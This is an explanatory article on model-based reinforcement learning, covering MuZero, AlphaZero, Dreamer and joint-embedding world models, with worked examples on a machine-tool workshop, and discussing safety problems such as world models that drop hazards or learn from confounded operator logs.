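# Model-based reinforcement learning outside games: how agents are trained for real environments, and the safety problems

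## How a self-play agent learns, and what a game gives it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to, so it can compare several actions before taking one.

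The best-known results come from games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). DeepMind's later programs needed less help from people. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from scratch. MuZero then learned the same games without a copy of the rules, and learned Atari video games as well (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020, *MuZero*).

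Playing games was never the only goal of this research. Planning programs had needed known rules or an accurate simulator, and in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) wrote that this had kept them out of robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. A program that learns the rules for itself might work in those fields, but how well it works depends on what the game provided besides its rules.

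### The parts of the problem

Suppose a machine cuts metal parts with a tool that is either sharp or worn. Every minute, a control program chooses between cutting and sharpening. Cutting with a sharp tool makes ten good parts and leaves the tool worn. Cutting with a worn tool makes four parts, and the tool stays worn. Sharpening makes no parts and leaves the tool sharp.

The agent is the control program. The environment is everything the agent observes and acts on: the tool, the metal and anyone who works beside the machine. The reward signal is the number of good parts each minute, and the reward function is the counter that produces this number. The policy is the program's rule for choosing actions, such as "always cut" or "sharpen a worn tool, cut with a sharp one".

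A sensible agent considers later rewards as well as the next one. The return is the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the expected return from a given situation.

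Suppose the tool is worn. Under "always cut" the return is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, which adds up to 40. Under the sharpening policy the machine makes nothing in the first minute, then ten parts, then nothing, then ten, and the return is about 47.4. Sharpening is the better choice although its immediate reward is zero, and an agent that looked only at the next reward would never make it. Now lower the discount factor to 0.5. "Always cut" is worth 8 and the sharpening policy about 6.7, so neglecting the tool becomes the right answer. The switch comes at a factor of two thirds. Somebody has to choose that number, and the machine offers no hint about which value is correct. (For Atari, MuZero's designers took 0.997 from earlier work; in board games they did not discount at all.)

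The formal version of this set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that what comes next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The workshop satisfies this assumption by construction, and chess almost does. A chess position does not show how often it has already occurred, yet repetition can end the game in a draw, so MuZero takes the last 100 board positions as its input in chess.

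Most agents outside textbooks cannot see the state directly. If the control program has only a vibration sensor, one noisy reading may fit a sharp tool and a worn one equally well. The review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition for this case, the partially observable Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary Markov decision process a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one, which accounts for errors and noise in measurement. The policy then maps beliefs to actions, where a belief assigns a probability to each state, such as a 70 per cent chance that the tool is worn. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who knows the probabilities of both the observations and the next states can in principle solve for the best policy. In practice, the agent has to learn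 these probabilities or act without them.

### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent in the workshop would estimate the return that follows each action in each state and correct the estimate after every trial. Over many minutes of cutting and sharpening, it would learn to sharpen a worn tool without representing the fact that sharpening makes a tool sharp.

A model-based agent learns that fact by using its trials to build a world model, which predicts what follows from a situation and an action. It then uses the model to calculate the consequences of its actions. Once it knows what each action does to the tool, it can compare 47.4 with 40 without using any more metal. The attraction is that the agent needs less experience, but its calculations can be no better than the model.

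Before MuZero, model-free agents held the records in Atari, where the screen is complicated and each decision is fairly simple, while programs that planned with known rules dominated chess and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison of learning with and without search, though only on one Atari game, Ms. Pacman. They kept MuZero's network size and amount of training constant, but removed the search and trained the network with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the return of each action. The resulting agent matched the final score of R2D2, then the leading model-free agent, but it improved more slowly than MuZero and finished far lower. The researchers conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal than the biased and noisy targets of Q-learning.

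### MuZero, one move at a time

MuZero's world model consists of three neural networks trained together. The first, the representation network, encodes recent observations as a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. In Atari, the input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The actions are included because an action in a video game may have no visible effect.

The second, the dynamics network, takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, the prediction network, takes any hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each move) and a value. MuZero feeds each new hidden state back into the dynamics network to produce a rollout, a sequence of steps predicted without playing the real game. Unlike in models that reconstruct observations, the hidden states only have to support correct predictions of reward,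 value and policy, so they need not resemble a board or a screen.

The planner, the part that compares possible action sequences, is a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of imagined futures from the present situation by running many short simulations, 800 for each move in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation starts at the root of the tree and follows the action with the highest score at every branching point until it reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried there. The score of an action is

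Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this action so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is the probability that the policy network gives the action, n is the number of earlier visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all actions at this branching point together. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. (In MuZero c starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the visits, but so slowly that the growth is negligible in searches of this size.)

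An example with two actions shows how the terms trade off. Action A has Q = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 20 visits. Action B has Q = 0.4, P = 0.4 and 4 visits, so N is 24 and its square root is about 4.9. A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4.9 / 21, or about 0.68. B scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 4.9 / 5, or about 0.89. The search explores B next, although A has the better average and the stronger recommendation from the network, because four visits provide little evidence against B. If B's average stays at 0.4, its score falls with every visit, and after five more visits the search returns to A.

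At the end of each simulation, MuZero runs the dynamics and prediction networks once on the newly reached action and adds a node to the tree. Then, for each action along the path, it sums the predicted rewards from that action onward and the value predicted at the end of the path, with discounting, and includes the total in the action's average. If action B averaged 0.40 over four visits and the new simulation returns 0.60, its average becomes 0.44.

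When the simulations finish, MuZero picks its move in the real game at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visits at the root. In Atari, a setting called the temperature is lowered during training, which makes the most-visited move more likely to be picked. If one move has 30 visits and the only alternative has 10, MuZero picks the first three times in four at the starting temperature of 1, and about 99 times in 100 at the final temperature of 0.25. It therefore tries moves that looked second best more often early in training.

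The program stores what happened in a replay buffer, a store of recent experience that holds the last million games in the case of board games. Training draws positions from this store. For each one, the networks start from the observations of that moment, step forward through the five actions that the agent really took next, and make their three predictions at every step. Training then adjusts the networks to shrink three errors:

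- the gap between the predicted reward and the reward that the game really gave;
- the gap between the predicted value and the return that followed, which is the final result in a board game and, in Atari, the rewards of the next ten steps plus the search's own estimate of the remainder;
- the gap between the predicted policy and the shares of visits that the search gave to each move.

The last of these drives the improvement. A search of 800 simulations usually chooses a better move than the policy network does alone, so the network learns to choose, without searching, moves that previously took a search to find. The next search then starts from a better policy and finds even better moves. By the end of training, the network has learned much of what the search used to work out. In Atari, MuZero played well even with one simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy network alone.

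MuZero's learned model is very good for planning in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about a tenth of a second of search per move and then allowed up to ten seconds, and its play kept improving as fast as that of AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules. In Atari the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and they suspect that the model is less accurate there. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) reports that the learned model generalises poorly when it has to evaluate policies unlike those it has seen, which limits how much planning can add. The P term in the search rule hides part of this weakness by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. MuZero seems to plan well partly because its search stays close to what it already does.

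MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go with a smaller network per step, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of 57 Atari games. But it averaged zero points in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which points are rare, while the human testers averaged 4,753. Planning well does not help an agent that never finds a reward, because the agent has nothing to learn from.

### AlphaZero, and an opponent that keeps pace

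AlphaZero runs nearly the same loop, with a program that implements the rules in place of the dynamics network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the search gets from the rules: the position that each sequence of moves leads to, whether the game has ended, and the score if it has. The rules also exclude illegal moves everywhere in the tree. Inside MuZero's tree, nothing blocks illegal moves, and a simulation can continue past checkmate. The network learns that certain moves never occur and that nothing changes after the game ends.

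"Without the rules" therefore needs qualifying. MuZero plans ahead without a copy of the rules, but they still govern the game it plays. The game provides the list of legal moves at the root of the search tree, where MuZero chooses its actual next move, and it also provides the final result.

Both programs learn board games by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves. AlphaZero started from random play, so its first opponent was just as weak, and simple blunders decided the games. Its opponent then improved as it did. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and that the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

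An agent learns most from a game when the result is in doubt, so it helps to have an evenly matched opponent. A beginner who plays a grandmaster loses whatever it tries, so the reward of −1 carries no information about which moves were less bad. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared two agents in a card game, one trained against its current self and the other only against a fixed strategy named Smart. Even against Smart, the self-play agent did better, winning 32.5 per cent of games to the other agent's 29.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to self-play acting as a moving curriculum, in which opponents are weak early and stronger later, so the games keep exposing mistakes that the current policy still makes. The margin is under three points in one card game, so the result illustrates the idea more than it proves it.

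A self-play agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors, and forget how to beat a style it abandoned long ago. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two remedies. Fictitious self-play draws the opponent at random from all previous versions. Prioritised fictitious self-play weights each opponent according to x, the agent's chance of beating it. With the weight x(1 − x), an even match counts 0.25 and an opponent that the agent beats nine times in ten counts 0.09, so most practice is against equals. Another weighting favours the opponents the agent finds hardest. In the Big 2 experiments, however, agents that trained against saved earlier versions did worse than agents that trained against their current selves, by about one to six points depending on the method and the test opponent.

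None of this applies to Atari, where MuZero plays alone and the game's designers set the difficulty. Most real-world tasks are similar. A robot that stacks boxes, for example, has no opponent that improves as it does. Engineers have since recreated such an opponent for a video-compression task by having an agent compete with its own past results.

### What a game supplies

Only some games provide an evenly matched opponent, but nearly all provide six other things. Descriptions of the algorithm hardly mention these because they are so easy to take for granted.

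The first thing a game gives a self-play agent is an exact score. The rules determine whether a finished game of chess is worth −1, 0 or +1, so the score is never wrong and takes almost no computation. Outside games, people rarely have a number that captures what they want. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists nine obstacles to practical use, including reward functions that are unspecified, combine several objectives or must reflect risk.

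Games are also easy to restart. Each one begins from the same position, whatever happened in the last, so the agent can replay the same opening a million times. A chemical plant, a road or a company's database has no such starting position, and no command restores it to an earlier state.

Failure in a game does no harm. AlphaZero's early games were nonsense throughout, but they wasted only computing time. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, and on a real system those mistakes can cause damage or injury. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* points out that where no simulator exists, the agent has to do all its exploring on the real system, and its developers can't ignore safety during training.

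Games also have a fixed set of states and actions. AlphaZero's network has an output for each of 4,672 conceivable moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi. The whole board is visible, and a move always has the same effect. MuZero relies on this regularity. Its dynamics network predicts exactly one outcome for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to later work and did not directly address games with hidden cards, such as poker. Real environments are noisy and partly hidden, and they can change while the agent is learning. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that their states and actions can also be numerous and complicated.

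These agents also need a great deal of practice. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, and the chess training took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version designed to use less data trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score fell from roughly 20 times the human level to roughly 7 times. Even 39 days of uninterrupted trial and error is a lot for one physical machine. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says the one fundamental difficulty in practical use, even when a task has a well-defined reward, is that safety, cost or time often prevents an agent from interacting with its environment freely and for long enough. An agent can practise in a simulator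 instead, but this helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

A game also gives the agent a reward that it cannot alter. No sequence of legal chess moves changes the value of checkmate or the code that records the result. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook builds this into the theory. In a passage reproduced in the notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the computation of the reward outside the agent, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is already true in a board game, but someone has to make it true for an agent acting in the real world, because the sensors, software and people that produce its reward are part of the environment it acts on.

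## Learning a world model from real environments

MuZero could learn the rules of chess because the game applied them at every move and returned an exact result. A machine tool or a busy road also has regularities, but nobody can write them all down, and sensors detect only part of what is happening. An agent that plans in these environments has to learn its world model from records of sensor measurements, the actions that followed, and what happened next. The designer chooses what the model must predict from those records, and that choice largely determines what information about the world the model retains.

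### The common form

Most world models estimate some version of

p(next state, reward, cost | state, action)

A world model gives the probability of each possible outcome when the agent takes a given action in a given state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, has the model also predict the next observation and a signal that the task has ended. The cost is a number that measures harm, separately from the reward. In the workshop, the cost could be 1 for a minute in which someone gets hurt and 0 otherwise. If the tool is sharp and the action is "cut", a good model gives nearly all the probability to "worn tool, ten parts, no injury" and a little to an injury.

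The state in this formula is internal, like MuZero's hidden state. The model computes it from the history of observations and actions, and it only has to separate the situations that the agent needs to tell apart. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

### Dreamer, step by step

The Dreamer agents learn such a model from images or other sensor readings. The third version outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, according to Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. At each time step t, its world model does four things:

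- The sequence model updates a recurrent memory from the previous memory, internal state and action: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)).
- The dynamics predictor guesses the new internal state z(t) from the memory alone, before the new observation arrives.
- The encoder takes the memory and the new observation x(t) and computes a better-informed distribution for z(t).
- The prediction heads use h(t) and z(t) together to predict the reward, whether the task continues, and the observation itself, which a decoder redraws pixel by pixel.

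The agent draws z(t) from the encoder when it has an observation. During imagination it has none, so it draws z(t) from the dynamics predictor, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) explains. An imagined rollout therefore needs only the sequence model, the dynamics predictor and the heads for reward and continuation, not the encoder or decoder. The rollout is useful only if the predictor's output resembles what the encoder would have produced.

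The training loss enforces that resemblance. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives it as a sum of three terms with fixed weights:

loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss measures the heads' errors. The dynamics and representation losses both measure the gap between the encoder's distribution q and the predictor's distribution p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible states. The dynamics loss reduces this gap by adjusting the predictor, and the representation loss does so by adjusting the encoder.

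Suppose the workshop model has a single internal variable with two values, sharp and worn. The agent has just cut with a sharp tool, and the vibration sensor gives a rough reading. The encoder puts 99 per cent on "worn", while the untrained predictor puts 10 per cent on it. The gap is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The dynamics loss raises the predictor's 10 per cent, so the model learns that cutting wears the tool. The representation loss pulls the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the internal states easier to predict. The representation loss has to be weak, because the easiest way for the two to agree is for the encoder to ignore the sensor.

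A second safeguard, free bits, switches both terms off once the gap is below 1 nat. The threshold applies to the total across the many variables in Dreamer's actual state, so it takes effect far too early in this tiny example, when the predictor has reached only about 35 per cent. Earlier world models needed different weights on the representation loss for simple and complicated images. With free bits and the small weight of 0.1, Dreamer worked across domains with the same settings.

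Dreamer's decoder matters for safety because it has to reconstruct the observation from the model's internal state. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that all information about the observation must therefore pass through that state, so in principle Dreamer cannot discard a hazard that the camera sees. However, the image error is summed over pixels, so a model with limited capacity can lose a small hazard and still have a low total error. A cable that covers 40 pixels out of 10,000, for example, makes up only 0.4 per cent of the picture.

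### Predicting only what planning needs

MuZero has no decoder, and its internal state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. TD-MPC2, a later system for continuous control such as moving a robot's joints, likewise learns its dynamics from reward and value predictions. This saves capacity that would otherwise go to irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls. Wang and colleagues note the drawback that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what the model preserves.

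Suppose the workshop machine has a guard, and a worker's hand is inside it in 50 of every 1,000 minutes. The machine makes ten parts a minute with a sharp tool whether the hand is there or not. Cutting injures the worker in 2 per cent of the minutes when the hand is inside, and never otherwise. Measured in parts, the reward, value and best action are the same in both situations. Representing the hand would not reduce any of MuZero's three training errors, so MuZero may give both situations the same internal state.

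Suppose engineers then add a cost predictor to the finished model and forbid cutting whenever the predicted chance of injury exceeds 0.5 per cent. If the model's internal state is the same in both situations, the best possible prediction is the average risk over all minutes, 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. The predictor is perfectly calibrated on average, but its prediction is always below the limit, so the machine keeps cutting even in the minutes when the true risk is 2 per cent.

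Training the cost predictor together with the rest of the model would help, because errors in predicting injuries would then teach the model to represent the two situations differently. This effect is weak when 1,000 minutes of data contain about one injury. It would be much stronger if the engineers assigned a cost to every minute with a hand inside the guard, which would give them 50 examples, but someone would have to think of the hazard first. An accident that stopped the machine would also lower the count of parts and so have some effect on the reward, but only after people had been hurt.

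*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* describes the opposite arrangement, in which a separate predictor learns the task reward during the first phase of training and the reward cannot shape the world model. During that phase, the model's other training objectives determine what it represents, so it can represent the hand even if the hand doesn't affect production.

Average accuracy would not reveal the fault in the workshop model. Wang and colleagues propose looking for decision-critical errors, which change which plans count as feasible, how the safest plans rank, or which action the agent takes. By this test, a missing hand is a serious error, while a blurred wall doesn't count. They also recommend checking how often hazards can be recovered from the model's internal state. Both tests need a list of hazards, so they have the same weakness as the cost predictor.

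### Predicting what the camera will show

Video models predict future observations in full. Google DeepMind's Genie learned controllable environments from video without action labels, and Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. Video predictions are easier to check for safety because a person can watch them and look for hazards, such as someone's hand in the wrong place.

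*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which uses a model of this type to train an agent. One network compresses each video frame, and a second predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and the action. The second network starts from random noise and refines its prediction in four passes, which is fast enough to run in real time on one graphics processor. Dreamer 4 was trained on a fixed set of recordings of the video game Minecraft and tested on obtaining diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to do this without playing the game during training, and it used a hundredth of the data that OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, had needed. The result shows that offline recordings can be enough for a long task in a game with exact rules, but it does not show that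 they are enough for a real environment such as a kitchen.

A world model can generate realistic video that gets cause and effect wrong. In recordings of people at a table, glasses mostly stay on it, because people take care not to push them off. A model trained on such recordings may show a glass staying on the table even after a robot arm has pushed it over the edge. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models such as Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions, and that this limited their use for training agents. They were arguing for a competing design, although Google DeepMind built both.

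Dreamer 4's designers also had to keep its world model from predicting outcomes from the task label alone. The agent receives this label for its current task. If players with the task "get diamonds" usually ended up with diamonds, a world model with access to the label might predict diamonds whatever the player did. The designers therefore let the policy and reward parts use the world model's representations but blocked the connection in the other direction, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the actions. The recordings can contain many other misleading correlations, which this design does not remove.

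### Predicting abstract features

A joint-embedding model has an encoder that turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and a predictor that estimates the features of a later observation from the current features and the action. Training compares the predicted features with the actual ones, without reconstructing the image. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains that the model therefore need not predict unpredictable noise, such as the exact motion of leaves behind a moving car. The approach also works in Dreamer, where *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) replaces image reconstruction with prediction of the encoder's own features.

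This objective has a degenerate solution in which the encoder gives every image the same features, so the prediction is always perfect but the features contain no information about the image. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) measured this in LeWorldModel, an earlier joint-embedding model, by using a linear formula to predict the positions of objects from its features. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The score was 0.95 when the loss included a term that forces the features to follow a bell curve in every direction, and 0.00 without that term.

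Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is the best-known model of this type. V-JEPA 2-AC adds an action-conditioned predictor to the pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, and plans movements for physical robots. However, a model can learn useful features without learning physics well. Meta's IntPhys 2 test uses pairs of videos that are alike until one breaks a physical law. People score close to 100 per cent on it, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance in many conditions.

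LeWAM trains all its parts together and has about 17 million parameters. It predicts its features five steps ahead. It also predicts the recorded operator's actions, so the features have to contain information useful for control. The training data consists of 235.5 hours of recordings from ten simulated tasks, with no rewards. The recordings include random movements and skilled human demonstrations.

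In the main test, Fu and colleagues gave LeWAM an image from 25 steps later in a recording and, in most tasks, 50 actions to reach the situation it showed. LeWAM succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts, against 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. Some goals were easy to reach by accident. In ToolHang, a task in which a robot hangs up a tool, random movements reached the goal 26 per cent of the time, so LeWorldModel's 35.4 per cent was not far above chance, whereas LeWAM reached 94.7 per cent. With goals 100 steps ahead, LeWAM averaged 46.2 per cent over four tasks, ranging from 82 per cent when moving a cube to about 3 per cent in a button puzzle.

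On physical robots, LeWAM completed 30 of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an imitation method without a world model, completed 35, and the larger robot model π0.5 completed 26. LeWAM's policy chose actions directly, without using the world model to plan, so the trials provide little evidence about how accurate the world model's predictions are outside a simulator.

A second model, also named LeWAM, provides a direct measurement of what such features leave out. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, added moving distractors to six simulated robot tasks. In five of them these were two grey boxes, larger than the objects the robot handled, that wobbled without touching anything. The researchers then tried to read positions from each model's internal state. For the robot and the objects that mattered, their LeWAM averaged an R² of 0.80.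 For the distractors it averaged 0.00, whereas a model that reconstructs images scored 0.73. When they trained a decoder to draw LeWAM's imagined futures in one task, the distractors were almost completely missing. (Information that a linear formula cannot read might still be present in another form, but the drawings suggest that little was left.)

Hegde and colleagues count this as a success, which it is for the wobbling boxes, but the boxes were irrelevant only because nothing in the data made them matter. A forklift that stayed well clear of the robot in every recording would look equally irrelevant, even though it could later come close. Training a model to reconstruct the image does not reliably prevent such omissions either. In the same experiment, a Dreamer model, which is trained this way, averaged only 0.19 on the distractors, with 0.81 in one task and 0.00 in another. Joint-embedding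 models can also make the opposite error. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models favoured distractors that stayed in view. A model's type is therefore a poor guide to what it drops, which has to be measured in each case.

### Recordings and the agent's own actions

All these models learn from recorded data, and it matters who chose the actions in that data. Passive data contain the results of actions that somebody else chose, often based on things the sensors did not record.

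In a hypothetical plant with a relief valve, a fault is present in 100 of 1,000 minutes. The operators can hear the fault as a rattle, but no sensor detects it. They open the valve in 90 of the 100 faulty minutes and in 10 of the 900 normal ones. During a fault, dangerous pressure follows in 20 per cent of minutes with the valve open and in 50 per cent with it closed. It never follows when there is no fault.

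| | Minutes with valve open | Dangerous | Minutes with valve closed | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators choose | 100 | 18 (18%) | 900 | 5 (0.6%) |
| Valve opens at random | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 | 25 (5%) |

A model that learns from the operators' log will predict that opening the valve makes danger about thirty times as likely, so an agent that plans with it will keep the valve shut. More recordings of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in this prediction. If an agent opens the valve at random, the rattle no longer influences the choice, as it did for the operators, and the model can learn from the data that opening the valve helps. However, this experiment produces 35 dangerous minutes, compared with 23 under the operators.

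A less drastic remedy is to replay expert movements with random noise added to the actions, as in one of LeWAM's datasets, so that every recording shows the effects of small variations. Another is to learn mostly from video without action labels, as Dreamer 4 does, and use only a small amount of labelled video. This makes web video a possible source of training data. But the model's ability to predict the effects of its own actions then depends on the small labelled part, so that part deserves the closest inspection.

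A model can also predict well for the actions in its data and badly for similar actions. A log records what happened when a gripper closed with a force of five newtons, but not what would have happened at six. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) points out that accurate prediction for the recorded action does not establish that the model correctly predicts how the effects of nearby actions compare. The study uses a simulator to try alternative actions from the same starting state. This is not possible with a physical system, because nobody can return it to exactly the same state.

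### What the sensors miss, and what people do

World models usually handle incomplete observation with memory. Dreamer's recurrent memory can in principle keep a fact for as long as it is useful, while other designs use a fixed window of observations. In its planning tests, the LeWAM model of Fu and colleagues predicts from two frames five steps apart, or a quarter of a second in the tasks recorded at 20 frames per second. If a person walked behind a cabinet one second ago, neither frame shows them, and the model cannot predict that they will come out on the other side. This hardly matters for a tabletop task, but Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle behind another object, predicts a clear path, and then has too little time to stop.

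People are also the hardest part of the environment to predict, because they can act quite differently in the same situation. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten wait at the kerb and the tenth steps two metres into the road. A model that gives a single answer and trains on squared error will learn to predict the average, a step of 20 centimetres. No pedestrian does that, and a car passing one metre from the kerb would appear to be safe. Fu and colleagues make the same point about averages to explain why they chose a policy that can keep several distinct actions separate, but their prediction of the next state still uses squared error.

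Dreamer draws its next state at random from a distribution, so if the model had learned the odds correctly, the pedestrian would step into the road in about one imagined future in ten. The agent also has to imagine enough futures, because with only five it would miss the step 59 per cent of the time.

People also change their behavior in response to the agent's policy. Pedestrians who discover that a vehicle always brakes for them may cross in front of it more often. Recordings made before the vehicle entered service cannot capture this change. A world model that assumes pedestrians have fixed habits will become less accurate as they get used to the vehicle, even if it predicted their behavior very well at first.

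### A world larger than the model

Machines and materials also change. Suppose the workshop buys a cheaper grinding wheel, and a sharpened tool now makes six parts a minute instead of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sharpening policy is now worth about 28, while "always cut" is still worth 40. An agent whose world model stopped learning before the purchase still estimates the value of sharpening at 47, so it keeps sharpening and loses almost a third of the return it could have had.

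Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think this situation is normal. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model is an approximation that the agent has to keep updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake" in the overview of their podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They have a stake in the argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

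More computing capacity makes an agent better, but the agent remains constrained whatever its size, so growing computers would not let its model catch up with the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes this argument formally. It treats the agent as a program running inside a larger computation that also contains its environment, and proves that such an agent is equivalent to one that faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states.

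An incomplete model can still be adequate. Two states are enough to run the workshop machine well, as long as the grinding wheel stays the same and nobody reaches inside the guard. Incompleteness becomes dangerous when something the model left out starts to matter. For this reason, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of a small agent in a big world as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The paper adds that existing artificial test environments represent this task poorly, partly because they change in unnatural ways.

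Continuous updating creates further safety problems. Each update can make the model wrong about something it used to predict correctly, so a test of last month's model does not cover this month's. An error can also keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. The agent that learned from the operators' log keeps the valve shut, so it collects no new data on what happens when the valve opens, and updates do not correct its mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers of such systems to record where each version came from, retest for old faults after every update, and be able to return to an earlier version.

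## Training an agent with the world model: robots, industrial plants and software

A world model predicts what follows from an action, and an agent can use these predictions to choose its actions in two ways. With model-predictive control, it compares possible plans each time it has to act. With training in imagination, it learns a policy beforehand by practising inside the model, then follows that policy. The choice affects how much computing the agent needs while it operates and whether it still needs the world model after training.

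### Replanning at every step

Model-predictive control repeats a short loop:

1. Work out the current state from the latest observations.
2. Propose many action sequences, each H steps long.
3. Use the world model to predict the states and rewards that each sequence leads to.
4. Score the sequences and search for better ones near the best.
5. Carry out only the first action of the winning sequence.
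6. Observe what really happened and return to step 1.

The score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards. Many systems add the value function's estimate for everything that comes after the last predicted step:

score = r(0) + γ × r(1) + … + γ^(H−1) × r(H−1) + γ^H × V(final state)

Here γ is the discount factor. In the workshop machine example, let γ be 0.9, with a horizon of two steps and no value term. When the tool is worn, "cut, cut" scores 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and "sharpen, cut" scores 0 + 9 = 9, so the agent sharpens. When the tool is sharp, the best plan is "cut, cut", which scores 13.6. The agent makes the first cut, finds that the tool is now worn, plans again and sharpens instead of making the second cut. The second cut was a poor choice, and it was in the plan only because the benefit of sharpening in the last step comes after the plan ends. For the same reason, an agent with a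 horizon of one step would never sharpen.

Replanning also limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the grinding wheel slips and the tool stays worn, the sensor shows this and the next plan starts from a worn tool. But replanning requires the world model to run for as long as the agent does, and fast enough to keep up with the machine.

### Practising in imagination

The loop that *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) used on physical robots is a good example of training in imagination. It has a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function).

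1. The actor controls the robot, and the program stores the experience in a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on sequences from the buffer.
3. Starting from stored situations, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results, for 16 steps.
4. The critic learns to predict the return of these rollouts.
5. The actor shifts towards actions whose return beat the critic's prediction.
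6. The updated actor takes over the robot, and the loop starts again.

Learning and acting run in parallel, so the robot does not have to wait. A single graphics processor can handle about 16,000 imagined situations at a time.

For a robot that acts 20 times a second, 16 steps last less than a second, so the critic has to supply the rest of the return. The program calculates the return R backwards from the end of the rollout, where it equals the critic's value v:

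R(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × v(t+1) + λ × R(t+1)]

λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the program uses the critic's estimate after a single predicted step, and at 1 it uses that estimate only after counting every predicted reward in the rollout.

Suppose the workshop agent has always chosen to cut. Its critic correctly values a worn tool at 40 and a sharp one at 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. In one rollout, the actor happens to sharpen a worn tool and then goes back to cutting. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 46 = 41.4, which is 1.4 more than the critic predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to sharpen. (The value of λ makes no difference here, because the rest of the rollout matches the critic's predictions.) If the model predicts the effects of sharpening correctly, the agent has found a better policy without working on any real metal.

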